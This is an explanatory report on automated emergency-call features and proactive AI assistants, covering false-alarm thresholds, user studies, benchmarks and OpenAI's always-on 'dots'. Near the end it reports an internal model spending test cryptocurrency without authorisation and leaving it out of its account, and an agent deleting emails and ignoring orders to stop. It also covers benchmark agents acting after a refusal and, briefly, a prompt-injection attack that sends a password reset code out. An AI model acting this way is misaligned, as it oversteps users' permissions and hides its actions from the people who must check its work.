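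False calls have continued. In Newser's *Smartwatch Calls 911 for Injured Hiker* (2025), a sheriff's deputy in Boise County, Idaho, says that dispatchers may get 20 calls a day in peak season, most of them false.

### Rescues, and accidents the software misses

The same features have brought help to people who could not call for it. Crash Detection made the call when a writer for AppleInsider lay unconscious and bleeding on a pavement late at night, and the writer was on the way to hospital within about half an hour. In June 2026, firefighters in Oregon rescued a driver trapped on a steep embankment after a watch alerted 911, according to KLCC's *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene* (2026). A month later, *Apple Watch SOS Feature Helps Save A Man Who Was Knocked Unconscious* (Heisler, 2026) described a similar rescue of a mountain biker.

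Such stories show that the calls sometimes matter, but not how often. Phong Le, the hiker in Newser's article, fell down a rocky slope in Colorado in October 2025. He heard his watch counting down and placed the call himself, and he isn't sure the watch saved his life.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often Apple's Crash Detection misses a crash. Apple says only that it cannot detect every crash. Dispatch centres have records of false calls, but there may be no record that anyone would use to connect a missed crash with the phone.

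Researchers have measured both errors for some other systems:

- *Pulse loss.* *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* reports that Google's system detected 67 percent of simulated cases, in which researchers blocked the blood flow to the arm. It made one unintended emergency call per 21.67 years of wear. That sounds rare, but a million wearers would produce about 126 such calls a day.
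- *Falls.* *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* tested a research system on 23 people at high risk of falling. It detected 27 of their 37 real falls and raised a false alarm every 46 days. Although it classified more than 99.9 percent of harmless movements correctly, only 37.5 percent of its alarms were real falls, because harmless movements are so much more common.

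The newest large count covers eCall, the emergency system built into cars. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) gives that proportion for Britain. According to Highways Magazine, three-quarters of the calls that people made by pressing a button in 2024 were false, compared with one-third of those that a collision triggered automatically, although some of the button presses were demonstrations at car dealers. In Bavaria, control centres report that over 90 percent of automatic alarms are false, according to *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* in the trade publication Euro Security. That figure combines phones and watches with other devices.

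### When a phone should call

With such unequal harms, the action threshold is very low. Suppose that one call in 100 after a real crash saves a life that would otherwise have ended 40 years early. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so the average benefit of calling is 210,000 minutes. If a false call takes up 30 minutes of other people's work, the threshold is

*p*\* = 30/(210,000 + 30)

or about one in 7,000. These figures are illustrative, but the conclusion survives large changes to them. If the benefit were only a tenth as large, the phone should still call when the chance of a real crash was one in 700. A system that is wrong nine times in ten is easily good enough by this standard.

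The calculation leaves out other people who need the dispatcher. As with false news summaries, some of the harm falls on people who never chose the feature. Suppose that a false call occupies the only operator for four minutes and that three other calls arrive each hour. On average, 0.2 calls will arrive during those four minutes and wait two minutes each. If one in 100 of these calls is so urgent that each minute's delay lowers the chance of survival by two percentage points, the false call causes an average of 0.2 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00008 deaths, or one death per 12,500 false calls. Valuing these deaths in the same way adds about 1,700 minutes to the harm from each false call and raises the threshold to about one in 125.

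The harm also grows faster than the number of calls. Pitkin County usually has one or two operators answering 911, and its 15 to 20 automated calls a day would come to two or three an hour over seven hours of skiing. If one operator handles calls that arrive at random and last four minutes on average, standard queueing theory gives these waits:

| Calls per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 minute |
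| 6 | 2.7 minutes |
| 12 | 16 minutes |

Each phone's call may look justified by itself even when all of them together overwhelm the centre.

On ski slopes, the probability that an automated call reports a real emergency may well be below one in 125. At the rates in early 2023, the four Colorado centres would have received well over 1,000 automated calls in a month, yet dispatchers had trouble recalling a skier saved by a watch. A call also helps less on the slopes, because another skier will usually see the accident, while a driver alone on a country road at night has no witness. A single threshold for both places will produce too many calls from the slopes or too few from the road.

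### Whether false alarms or misses do more damage to trust

False calls also affect how people respond to the next alarm. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, technical report 2006, journal version 2007) distinguishes two ways of trusting a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work when it is silent.

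Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were wrong in 32 of 80 trials. In one group the errors were all false alarms, and in the other they were all misses. The researchers told both groups which error to expect.

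| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Accuracy in telling failures from safe readings (*d*′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm missed failures responded quickly when it did sound, but they watched the gauge more and tracked the target less well. Students who got false alarms responded slowly even to correct ones because they checked the gauge first, and they also kept checking it when the alarm was silent. They did worse on the gauge task than students who had no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

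The experiment was small, with eight students in each group, and other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance a little. In this experiment's task, an attentive student could catch the failures that the alarm missed. An unconscious driver can't do that, so the result doesn't show that a missed crash is less serious than a false call. But it gives designers another reason to treat false calls as harmful, because they weaken the response to real ones.

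In late December 2022, the sheriff of Grand County, Colorado, told dispatchers to ignore automated calls from the slopes if nobody spoke. This saved work, but it meant dispatchers could ignore a correct call from an unconscious skier's phone. Aspen Mountain put up signs asking skiers to update their phones or turn off the feature. Skiers who turned it off and forgot to turn it back on would not have it on the drive home.

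### Reducing false calls without missing crashes

Using more evidence about the situation would help more than raising the threshold everywhere. A phone can use GPS to recognise a ski area and require stronger signs of a crash there. It can also check whether the person moves after the jolt. Google's watch cancels its check-in if the wearer moves an arm purposefully, and Apple's Fall Detection doesn't call automatically if the wearer is moving. Neither check requires the person to notice an alarm. Someone who keeps skiing for another minute is probably fine, but a similar check is harder in a car, where the phone may keep moving when its owner can't.

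Trina Dummer, who ran Summit County's dispatch centre, suggested instead that Apple set up its own call centre. Some alarm services for older people already work this way. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* followed 216 people in the Czech Republic whose alarms went to a monitoring centre. Of 4,409 alarms, most triggered by pressing a button, only 16.6 percent needed the centre to intervene. If Apple had to screen its own calls, it would pay for the false ones and have a stronger reason to prevent them. The extra step would delay help for people who were hurt, so the centre would have to pass on silent calls within seconds unless it had good evidence that they were false.

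## Experiments with AI assistants that step in unasked

Most phones never need to call an ambulance, but an AI assistant that follows someone's work can offer help every few minutes. Its mistakes usually do less harm than a missed crash, but they can happen many times a day. Researchers have tested such assistants on volunteers, and in 2026 they also published several benchmarks, standard tests that score different AI models on the same tasks.

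### Two email assistants with opposite errors

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested an email assistant much like Horvitz's LookOut. It highlighted sentences that looked like meeting requests, and users could click a highlight to get a shortcut for adding the meeting to their calendar. The assistant had an eager version and a cautious version, and both were right about 10 of the 20 test emails.

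| | Eager version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting requests found | 5 | 5 |
| Meeting requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| Other emails highlighted by mistake | 8 | 2 |
| Other emails left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Users' acceptance afterwards, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

The researchers recruited 400 online workers, gave each one version, and analysed responses from the 325 who passed attention checks. People were more willing to use the eager version and rated it about 13 percentage points more accurate than the cautious one. The researchers had expected the cautious version to do better, because designers generally assume that false alarms annoy people more than misses.

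Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this is because the eager version's errors were easier to recover from. A user can ignore a mistaken highlight, but after a miss they have to spot the request and enter the meeting by hand. If ignoring a highlight takes 3 seconds and entering a meeting takes 30, the eager version's errors waste 84 seconds and the cautious version's waste 246. If the assistant sent invitations instead, and each mistaken one took five minutes to explain, the eager version would waste 41 minutes and the cautious one 14.

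In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, false alarms did more damage than misses. The results may differ because each false alarm drew the students away from another task to check a gauge, whereas a highlight appears in an email the user is already reading.

The email experiment probably exaggerates people's preference for the eager version. The counts in the table imply that users of the eager version had only 7 meetings to arrange, while users of the cautious version had 13. Some users of the cautious version may have given it lower ratings because they had more work. The researchers also didn't vary how hard it was to recover from an error, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

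Before starting, some participants saw a dial showing the assistant's accuracy, a few examples of its decisions, or a slider for making it more or less eager. These introductions, which took about 15 seconds to read, raised acceptance of the cautious version from 4.56 to 5.23 but made no significant difference to the eager one. The slider worked at least as well as the others, although the assistant apparently made the same errors wherever people set it. A feeling of control can evidently make people more accepting of software that is no better, which is a reason not to rely on ratings alone.

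### Programming assistants that offer help

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured people's work as well as their opinions. They asked 65 students to program for 20 minutes with an ordinary AI chatbot and 20 minutes with an assistant that also made suggestions unasked. The assistant usually waited until the student had been idle for five seconds, and left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. It offered help immediately if the code produced an error. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open or ignore.

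Each student tried one of three versions. The second could also preview a suggested change in the student's code, while the third made more suggestions and waited only five seconds between sets.

| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with the chatbot | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

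The frequent version improved students' work about as much as the one with previews, but fewer than half of the students preferred it to the chatbot. A company that measured only productivity would have missed this. Students opened more of its suggestions than of the basic version's (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had also removed some of the model's guiding instructions from the frequent version, so frequency may not entirely explain its unpopularity. But in *Oops, Not Now*, the players who complained also objected more to the interruptions than to what the AI helper offered.

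The assistant could read the student's code, while the chatbot had only what the student typed or pasted into it, so the gains over the chatbot don't show how much it helps to offer suggestions unasked. Several students said they preferred the assistant because it could read their code. A chatbot that could also read the code but responded only when asked would have been a fairer comparison, and the gains over it might have been much smaller.

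Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated some of these features in *Assistance or Disruption?*. Eighteen people each used three versions of a programming assistant. The first responded only when asked. The second also stepped in at natural breaks in the work and could edit the code directly. The third added a visible cursor that showed where the AI was in the code, and attached conversations to the lines they concerned.

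People understood the second version's responses faster than the first's, but the second version disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the AI was doing. The third version significantly reduced both problems. A cursor shows where the AI is working and what it is changing, whereas Clippy, though also visible, had an animation that gave no information about the state of the document. Even so, some participants felt they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it. An undo button wouldn't help with that, because the code may be exactly what they wanted.

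### Working overnight and working without permission

An assistant can also avoid interrupting by doing the work when the user is away. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 students and professionals to judge 14 written scenarios. In three of them, an AI agent could do extra work either immediately, competing with the user's current task, or while the user slept.

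Participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work in only 26.7 percent of cases, but they accepted overnight help in 97.8 percent, even when they would have to correct it in the morning. These two kinds of help differed in quality as well as timing. When only the timing differed, overnight help raised acceptance by 67.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 52 to 82).

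The scenarios made immediate help look particularly bad. In one, the user was finishing a job application that needed 8 units of a limited AI allowance, and the agent's extra work would have left only 4, which hardly anyone would accept. A later question is more informative because the immediate help threatened no deadline, used nothing the user needed and took only ten minutes to review. Participants still preferred overnight help in 64.4 percent of cases. One participant who did not pointed out that people can't correct an agent that goes wrong while they are asleep.

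That objection matters more when the agent does more than prepare work. The user can check an email the agent drafts overnight before it goes out, but if the agent also sends it, the user can't catch a mistake in time. The threshold for acting should therefore be much higher. The near-universal acceptance of overnight help supports letting agents prepare work overnight, but doesn't support letting them act on it.

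Oh and colleagues also tested how people react when an agent oversteps its permission. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to ask before adding anything to their calendar. It asks once, but two days later it adds a 15-minute language review without asking. The time is free and the entry is correct. Across such scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, but rose by only 1.27 when an agent started respecting them. In one sequence, trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final action as highly appropriate.

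Asking too often also reduced trust when the user had told the agent to go ahead, though participants minded this less. Participants chose between an agent that did perfect work but ignored the user's wishes about asking, and one that followed those wishes but left something out. When the user wanted to approve each action, they chose the agent that asked 68.3 percent of the time. When the user had delegated the task, they chose the agent that went ahead without asking only 15 percent of the time, so most people accepted an unnecessary question to get better work.

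These are reactions to stories about other people who had given explicit instructions. They show how people judge an agent that disobeys, but not how much initiative they would accept from one that hadn't been told whether to ask first.

### Predicting when someone wants help

A benchmark for unprompted help has to reward a model for doing nothing when nobody wants help. Otherwise, a model that interrupts constantly will get a high score. The usual measures are precision, the share of interventions that come at a good moment, and recall, the share of good moments that the model catches. Errors of commission lower precision, and errors of omission lower recall.

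Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and noted when people turned to an AI chatbot. They then had models predict from the previous five minutes of activity whether the person needed help. The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4 percent of the time, with a precision of 60.8 percent and a recall of 81.1 percent. GPT-4o-mini identified 96.2 percent of the moments when people wanted help, but only because it predicted a need for help in nearly every case.

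Even DeepSeek's precision would be much lower in ordinary use. The published figures imply that people wanted help at half of the moments in the test, and that the model gave a false alarm at about 52 percent of the others. If people want help at only one moment in 20, the same error rates give a precision of

0.05 × 0.811 / (0.05 × 0.811 + 0.95 × 0.523) = 0.075

so more than nine interventions in ten would be unwanted. The real figure should be somewhat better, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult moments for the test and left out easy ones such as periods of inactivity.

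These models are old now, and training also helps. Training on 741 real examples raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 57.3 to 74 percent, while training on the same number of artificial examples raised it only to 62.1 percent. A harder problem, similar to the flaw in Clippy's letter rule, is that the benchmark treats opening a chatbot as the sign that someone wants help. Some people who open one would still dislike an interruption, and others who never do might have welcomed an offer.

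### Why models speak too early

PITCH, a benchmark for group chats, is based on people's judgements of timing. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, to discuss research or plan a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could have contributed. The members of each group then marked the best moment and the range of acceptable moments for each message, or said it should not appear at all.

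The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the most realistic test, a model received the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message. The decision to post was final.

| | Hit someone's best moment | Hit someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
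| People outside the group, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best at deciding live, chose a moment that a group member considered best 32.8 percent of the time, well above the average for the human outsiders. Group members agreed on a single best moment for only 30 percent of messages, although 77 percent of messages had at least one moment that everybody found acceptable.

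Mistimed messages were nearly always too early. Models posted 46.4 percent of messages before anyone's acceptable range began and only 1 percent after every range had ended. Wang and colleagues used another AI model to classify the models' stated reasons for posting. In 92.8 percent of cases, the reason was that the message was relevant, and only 0.14 percent concerned whether to wait for a better moment.

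Part of the problem is that a model that decides in real time whether to post has many chances to post too early. Suppose the acceptable range starts after 22 turns, and the model has a 2.8 percent chance of wrongly deciding to post at each earlier turn. It will then post too early 46 percent of the time (1 − 0.972²²). The human outsiders faced the same difficulty and were too early 39.7 percent of the time. An assistant that checks every few seconds whether to interrupt needs a very low error rate at each check, or a rule that makes it wait.

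### Acting, staying silent and accepting a refusal

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) tests whether agents can operate a simulated Android phone on behalf of four fictional users, including a student and a grandmother. It has 64 tasks in which nobody gives an instruction. The agent receives the time, the place, the screen contents and a history of the user's actions, and must decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. For example, it might order the coffee a user usually has on arriving at work. If it asks, another AI model plays the user and accepts or refuses.

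The benchmark reports separately how often an agent acts when it should, stays silent when it should, and stops after a refusal. One combined score would hide differences between these abilities. Qwen3.5-397B stayed silent in 73.7 percent of the cases where it should have, but acted in only 31.8 percent of the cases that called for action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on acting when it should, at 70.8 percent.

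Claude also had the highest overall success rate. Its scores on the easy and hard tasks imply that it failed 20 of the 64, which gives these approximate counts:

| Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures | Share | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted intervention | 60% | 12 |
| False passivity, or failing to act when it should | 20% | 4 |
| Trouble operating the phone | 15% | 3 |
| Acting after a refusal | 5% | 1 |

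Errors of commission were clearly the main problem, but the sample is too small to estimate how often the model would ignore a refusal. The count also gives ordering an unwanted coffee the same weight as failing to set an alarm before a flight, although the second could do far more harm. Acting after a refusal is arguably the worst failure, even when little is at stake, because the user has already said no.

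Oh and colleagues tested two newer Anthropic models in Proactivity-Gym, a set of ten simulated scenarios lasting 7 to 10 days each. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.1 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work. But its timing was correct, with urgent work put first and the rest postponed, in only 51.7 percent of cases, and it matched the user's wishes about whether to prepare, suggest or act in 52.4 percent. All the other models in the main test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, scored below 20 percent on timing. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer improved its work but hardly changed how well it respected users' wishes. Better models may therefore do the work well long before they are good at judging whether to do it unasked.

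### Interruption budgets

Developers can limit how often an assistant may interrupt. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, call this limit an interruption budget. They tested it on questions that agents ask during tasks the user has requested, such as changing a flight or finding a product. Once an agent had used up its budget, it had to continue without asking.

They also put a price on each question, because some demand more of the user than others:

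cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

Here *r* is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. An AI model assigns both scores. A clear question about which size a shopper wants might score 18 and 9, for which the formula gives 1.2. A muddled question about a price that the agent could look up might score 10 and 1, which gives 2.4. Human judges also compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they agreed with this measure 75 percent of the time about which conversation took more effort.

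Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per customer-service session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73 percent and kept 86 to 94 percent of the agents' task score. On scales from 0 to 100, the average demand on attention fell from 29.5 to 13.7 and the average task score from 49.4 to 44.7. A limit is therefore worthwhile for someone willing to give up about 0.3 points of task score to reduce the demand on their attention by one point. Someone buying milk might accept that trade, but someone who would miss a flight if the task failed probably would not.

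The researchers also tried a method closer to Horvitz's rule, in which the agent estimated each question's value and asked only if that outweighed the burden of asking. Its average attention cost was 30.7, slightly higher than with no restriction. Fu and colleagues' PRISM experiments had a similar result. A fixed limit still works when the agent overrates its own questions.

When they asked users questions, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much task score per unit of user attention as any of the other six models. But AI models played all the users in these tests, and simulated users don't lose their train of thought when an agent interrupts them.

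The same idea could apply to unprompted offers. Suppose an assistant may interrupt three times a day and expects the third-best opportunity to save the user 3 minutes. It should then skip any offer that would save less. This makes the assistant compare an offer with later ones, which the models in the group chats almost never did. However, a budget should not cover approval prompts for irreversible actions, since an agent that has run out of questions might go ahead without permission. Zhang and colleagues likewise exempted confirmations that the rules of the task required.

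### Measuring whether an interruption helped

Most of these studies measure whether people liked an intervention or thought it well timed, not whether it helped. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' judgements can't establish whether a message would have improved the discussion, because posting it might have changed everything that followed. Short experiments also don't show how people will feel after a month. Participants in the email study spent about ten minutes on it, and Clippy also made a good first impression before people came to dislike it.

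AI judges may be a poor substitute for human ones. In Proactivity-Gym, AI judges gave Claude Opus 5 more than 4.5 out of 5 for being understandable and for seeming competent, although in about half of cases it didn't follow the user's wishes about when to ask. The judges' trust ratings depended mostly on the quality of the work, whereas the human participants lost trust after the assistant acted without permission just once.

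A more direct method is to withhold some offers at random and compare the results with and without them. Suppose an offer saves an average of one minute on tasks whose length has a standard deviation of eight minutes. By a common rule of thumb, detecting the difference takes about 1,024 tasks (16 × 8²) with the offer and as many without. Collecting that many is difficult for a laboratory with 18 or 65 volunteers but easy for a company with a million users.

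The company could also have its software make a few offers it would normally hold back. This would help to reveal when the software should have offered help but didn't, which product logs don't record. Such tests suit suggestions that are easy to ignore, but nobody should randomly withhold emergency calls to measure how many lives they save.

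## Always-on AI agents in 2026

In most of those experiments, people used an assistant for one session, on tasks the researchers had set. An always-on agent stays connected to someone's real email, calendar and files for months. OpenAI launched such an agent, called dots, on 29 September 2026. Each user gets one dot, which appears as a fuzzy cartoon character and runs on the company's GPT-6 Astra model. It has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026).

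OpenAI had already tried a simpler form of unprompted help in 2025 with ChatGPT Pulse, which researched topics for the user and presented the results as suggestions. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. A dot can make the same mistake, but it can also do work on the finished project.

### How a dot looks for work

Users of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, give each dot goals and define what it can do on its own (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). When the user isn't working with it, the dot reads their connected apps and looks for ways to help. OpenAI calls this "proactive research" and limits it to read-only tools, which can't change data (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only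 Research When Nobody Is Asking*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a dot might do. A dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

Limiting this stage to reading keeps most mistakes minor, since a wrong guess usually produces only a message the user didn't want. It also partly protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in a web page or an email. OpenAI warned in its advice on ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, that such an attack could send a password reset code from the user's Gmail to a malicious website. Read-only tools make that harder, though hidden instructions could still influence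 what the dot suggests later.

Agents' messages have become more intrusive. On 28 October, OpenAI began letting dots text their users first, in a test for American Pro subscribers, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users have to turn texting on. Unlike an item in a list, a text can interrupt someone at dinner, so the action threshold for sending one should be higher.

Early reviews were favourable. In *Dots opens up* (2026), Ortiz says she was one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, but set up a dot on a whim and was amazed by what it flagged without further input. Her change of mind is encouraging, but Clippy also tested well with new users. Nobody has published figures on how many of a dot's suggestions people still welcome after three months.

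### What a dot may do alone

A new dot can use only its own computer. In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), Voorhees reports that the dot asked for access to other tools as tasks required them, and that these requests felt natural rather than annoying. Asking at that moment, instead of asking for everything during set-up, lets the user see what the access is for. However, permission given for one task may remain in place for work the user hasn't thought about.

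The controls get stricter as an action's effects spread further:

| Kind of action | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Reading apps while the user is away | Connect the app beforehand |
| Research and drafts on the dot's own computer | Give the dot a goal, or nothing |
| Sensitive actions in the user's accounts | Approve the action |
| Paying through Wallet | Review the purchase and confirm it with a fingerprint or face |

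One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. He might never have noticed the omission himself, and approving the invoice took him a few seconds. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues accepted this kind of help most readily, where the assistant does the work in advance and leaves the decision to the user.

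Deciding which actions are sensitive is the difficult part. OpenAI has considered this since at least 2025, when it released Operator, a web-browsing agent. Its *Operator System Card* describes sorting tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it, with buying the wrong shoes as an example. These criteria are reasonable, but Waghmare and Sufi's register showed how easily two assessments of the same tool can differ.

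Users can change when a dot acts without asking by writing Custom Rules. Suppose, with made-up figures, that someone lets a dot send routine emails without asking because a wanted email saves two minutes and an unwanted one usually takes five minutes to sort out. Sending then saves time on average only if the chance that the email is wanted is above 5/7, or 0.71. But if one unwanted email in 50 upsets an important client and takes ten hours to put right, the average time lost to an unwanted email rises from 5 minutes to almost 17, and the threshold rises to 0.89. A rule for a whole category of actions has to allow for the worst case in that category, which users usually don't have in mind when they write the rule.

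OpenAI also runs a separate check before a dot acts. This helps more if the check and the dot make different mistakes. Suppose a dot proposes a wrong email one time in 50, and the check stops nine in ten of these. One email in 500 would then be wrong, which is within the limit of four in a thousand from the earlier example of an email that nobody can recall. But if the check misses half of the wrong emails because the same misleading messages affect both systems, one email in 100 would be wrong, and the dot should still ask before sending.

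OpenAI sets a stricter default for its workspace agents, which teams share. According to *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent always asks by default before it changes anything in a connected app. Depending on the app, the team can switch this to "Never ask" or set approvals for particular actions. Choosing "Never ask" can therefore remove every approval request, including those for deleting files.

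### Purchases and the activity record

On 13 November OpenAI introduced Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things. Before each payment the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with biometrics such as Face ID, according to OpenAI's release notes, *Note de lansare* (2026). Wallet gives the merchant a substitute card number, so neither the dot nor the merchant sees the real one. Approving the payment does not confirm the order, and OpenAI tells users to check the merchant's confirmation.

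This is the strictest control on a dot, and it is probably right for most purchases. If reviewing a purchase takes 10 seconds and returning a wrong one takes 20 minutes, the dot should ask if it is wrong more than once in 120 purchases. For a repeat order of milk, where a mistake might take a minute to fix, asking saves time only if the dot is wrong more than one time in six. Few people would mind a question about milk, but ten questions a week might annoy them.

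The review shows what the user is about to buy, but not the cheaper alternatives that the dot passed over. Microsoft's subscribers in Australia had a similar problem. A fingerprint also proves who approved a purchase, but that person may not have read the total.

A dot keeps a list of recent activity. Ortiz reports that in December OpenAI added a view of background work where users can monitor, stop or redirect tasks. This helps because a user who notices a mistake halfway through can still prevent the rest of it. In the early version, all of a dot's work appeared in one long conversation, and Voorhees found that search did not cover it, so a user who wanted to know on Friday what the dot did on Tuesday had to scroll back through the conversation.

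### Who can use dots

Within about two months, OpenAI extended dots from its most expensive plans to a much larger group:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Pro (except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK) and Business Premium; Enterprise as a test, off by default |
| 28 October | Dots can text their users first (test for Pro users in the US) |
| 13 November | Wallet for adult Pro users in the US |
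| 2 December | Plus, Pro and both Business plans worldwide; Wallet for Plus users in the US |

OpenAI also announced on 2 December that dots "are enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise", its plan for large organisations. Ortiz writes that OpenAI will turn dots on by default on 13 January, and that organisations can try them at no extra cost until then. Either way, Enterprise customers go from opt-in to opt-out, the opposite of Microsoft's change to Recall.

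The new default is less drastic than Recall's original one. It probably only lets employees create a dot, rather than starting an agent that reads everyone's email, since a dot needs permission to use other tools. But the default applies unless the employer changes it, and the people who write to the employer's staff have no say.

### Meta's Muse and Google's CC

OpenAI built dots partly as an answer to Muse, Meta's personal agent. Meta launched Muse to its enormous consumer audience, and the app topped the download charts, while OpenAI began with high-end subscribers, mostly developers (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). On the day OpenAI launched dots, Meta connected Muse to tools that small businesses use. People who download Muse have chosen it, but they may be less able than developers to foresee what an agent could do with access to their email, so cautious defaults matter more for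 Muse.

Muse can also join a user's private network of devices through a service called Tailscale. A dot can work on only one Mac at a time, and the user has to authorise it from that Mac. Voorhees found this frustrating when trying to reach a second computer from a coffee shop. The restriction limits how far a mistake can spread, but it seems a clumsy way to do so.

In December 2025, Google's experimental division, Google Labs, began testing a more modest design called CC, an agent that reads a user's Gmail, calendar and files and emails them a briefing each morning. According to Google's announcement, CC also prepares email drafts and calendar links, and the user can reply to correct it or ask for something. Google offered it first to adults in the United States and Canada, starting with paying subscribers. The briefing works much like a dot's proactive research, but it arrives once a day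 and leaves the next step to the user. This prevents the most harmful mistakes, but it also means CC can't give unprompted help with anything that can't wait until morning.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Permission settings can't cover every situation, so an agent's behaviour also depends on how its developer trained the underlying model. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in a constitution for its Claude models. A model may not behave as these documents describe.

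OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent should fill in the details of incomplete instructions itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October also asked models to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals they may pursue and the side effects, such as spending, that the user accepts. It told them to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking too many questions, which is close to a verbal form of Horvitz's rule.

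OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

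An agent that acts unprompted has few instructions to follow. A dot that finds an overcharge on a bill has a general goal, perhaps a few rules, and no request, so the model has to guess what the user wants. In Proactivity-Gym, even the best model matched users' wishes about whether to prepare, suggest or act only about half the time. The emphasis on judgement makes sense for models that have good judgement, but until there is better evidence that they do, approval rules outside the model have to be the main safeguard.

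The Model Spec also includes a commitment to optimise for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This matters more once a dot can shop, because a company that earned money from purchases would have a reason to set a low threshold for suggesting them, just as a subscription seller gains from renewals that customers don't want.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone has told it to do. It asks Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within the scope of what people have asked and authorised, and being honest about what it did and any mistakes it made. It also encourages Claude to volunteer information that the user would want, so the threshold for unprompted speech is much lower than for unprompted action.

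The constitution says that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time during a long task. It suggests that Claude find a way to put the question to someone while it continues with other work, or make choices that are clear and reversible. But it advises special caution before destructive actions, when stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This advice is especially sensible for overnight work, when a question may go unanswered for eight hours.

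### Going too far with a requested task

Agents' unwanted actions often happen during a task that somebody requested. OpenAI has published a report about an internal model that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation while it was working, then left the spending out of its account of the work. The financial loss was presumably small because the currency was for testing. The omission is more worrying, because a person who relied on the model's account would not have known to look for the spending.

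Another case involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, and told it to wait for her approval before acting. It had done this well on a small test inbox. On her real one it began deleting emails and kept going after she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer to halt it. Yue said the large inbox had made the conversation so long that the software condensed it and lost her instruction to wait.

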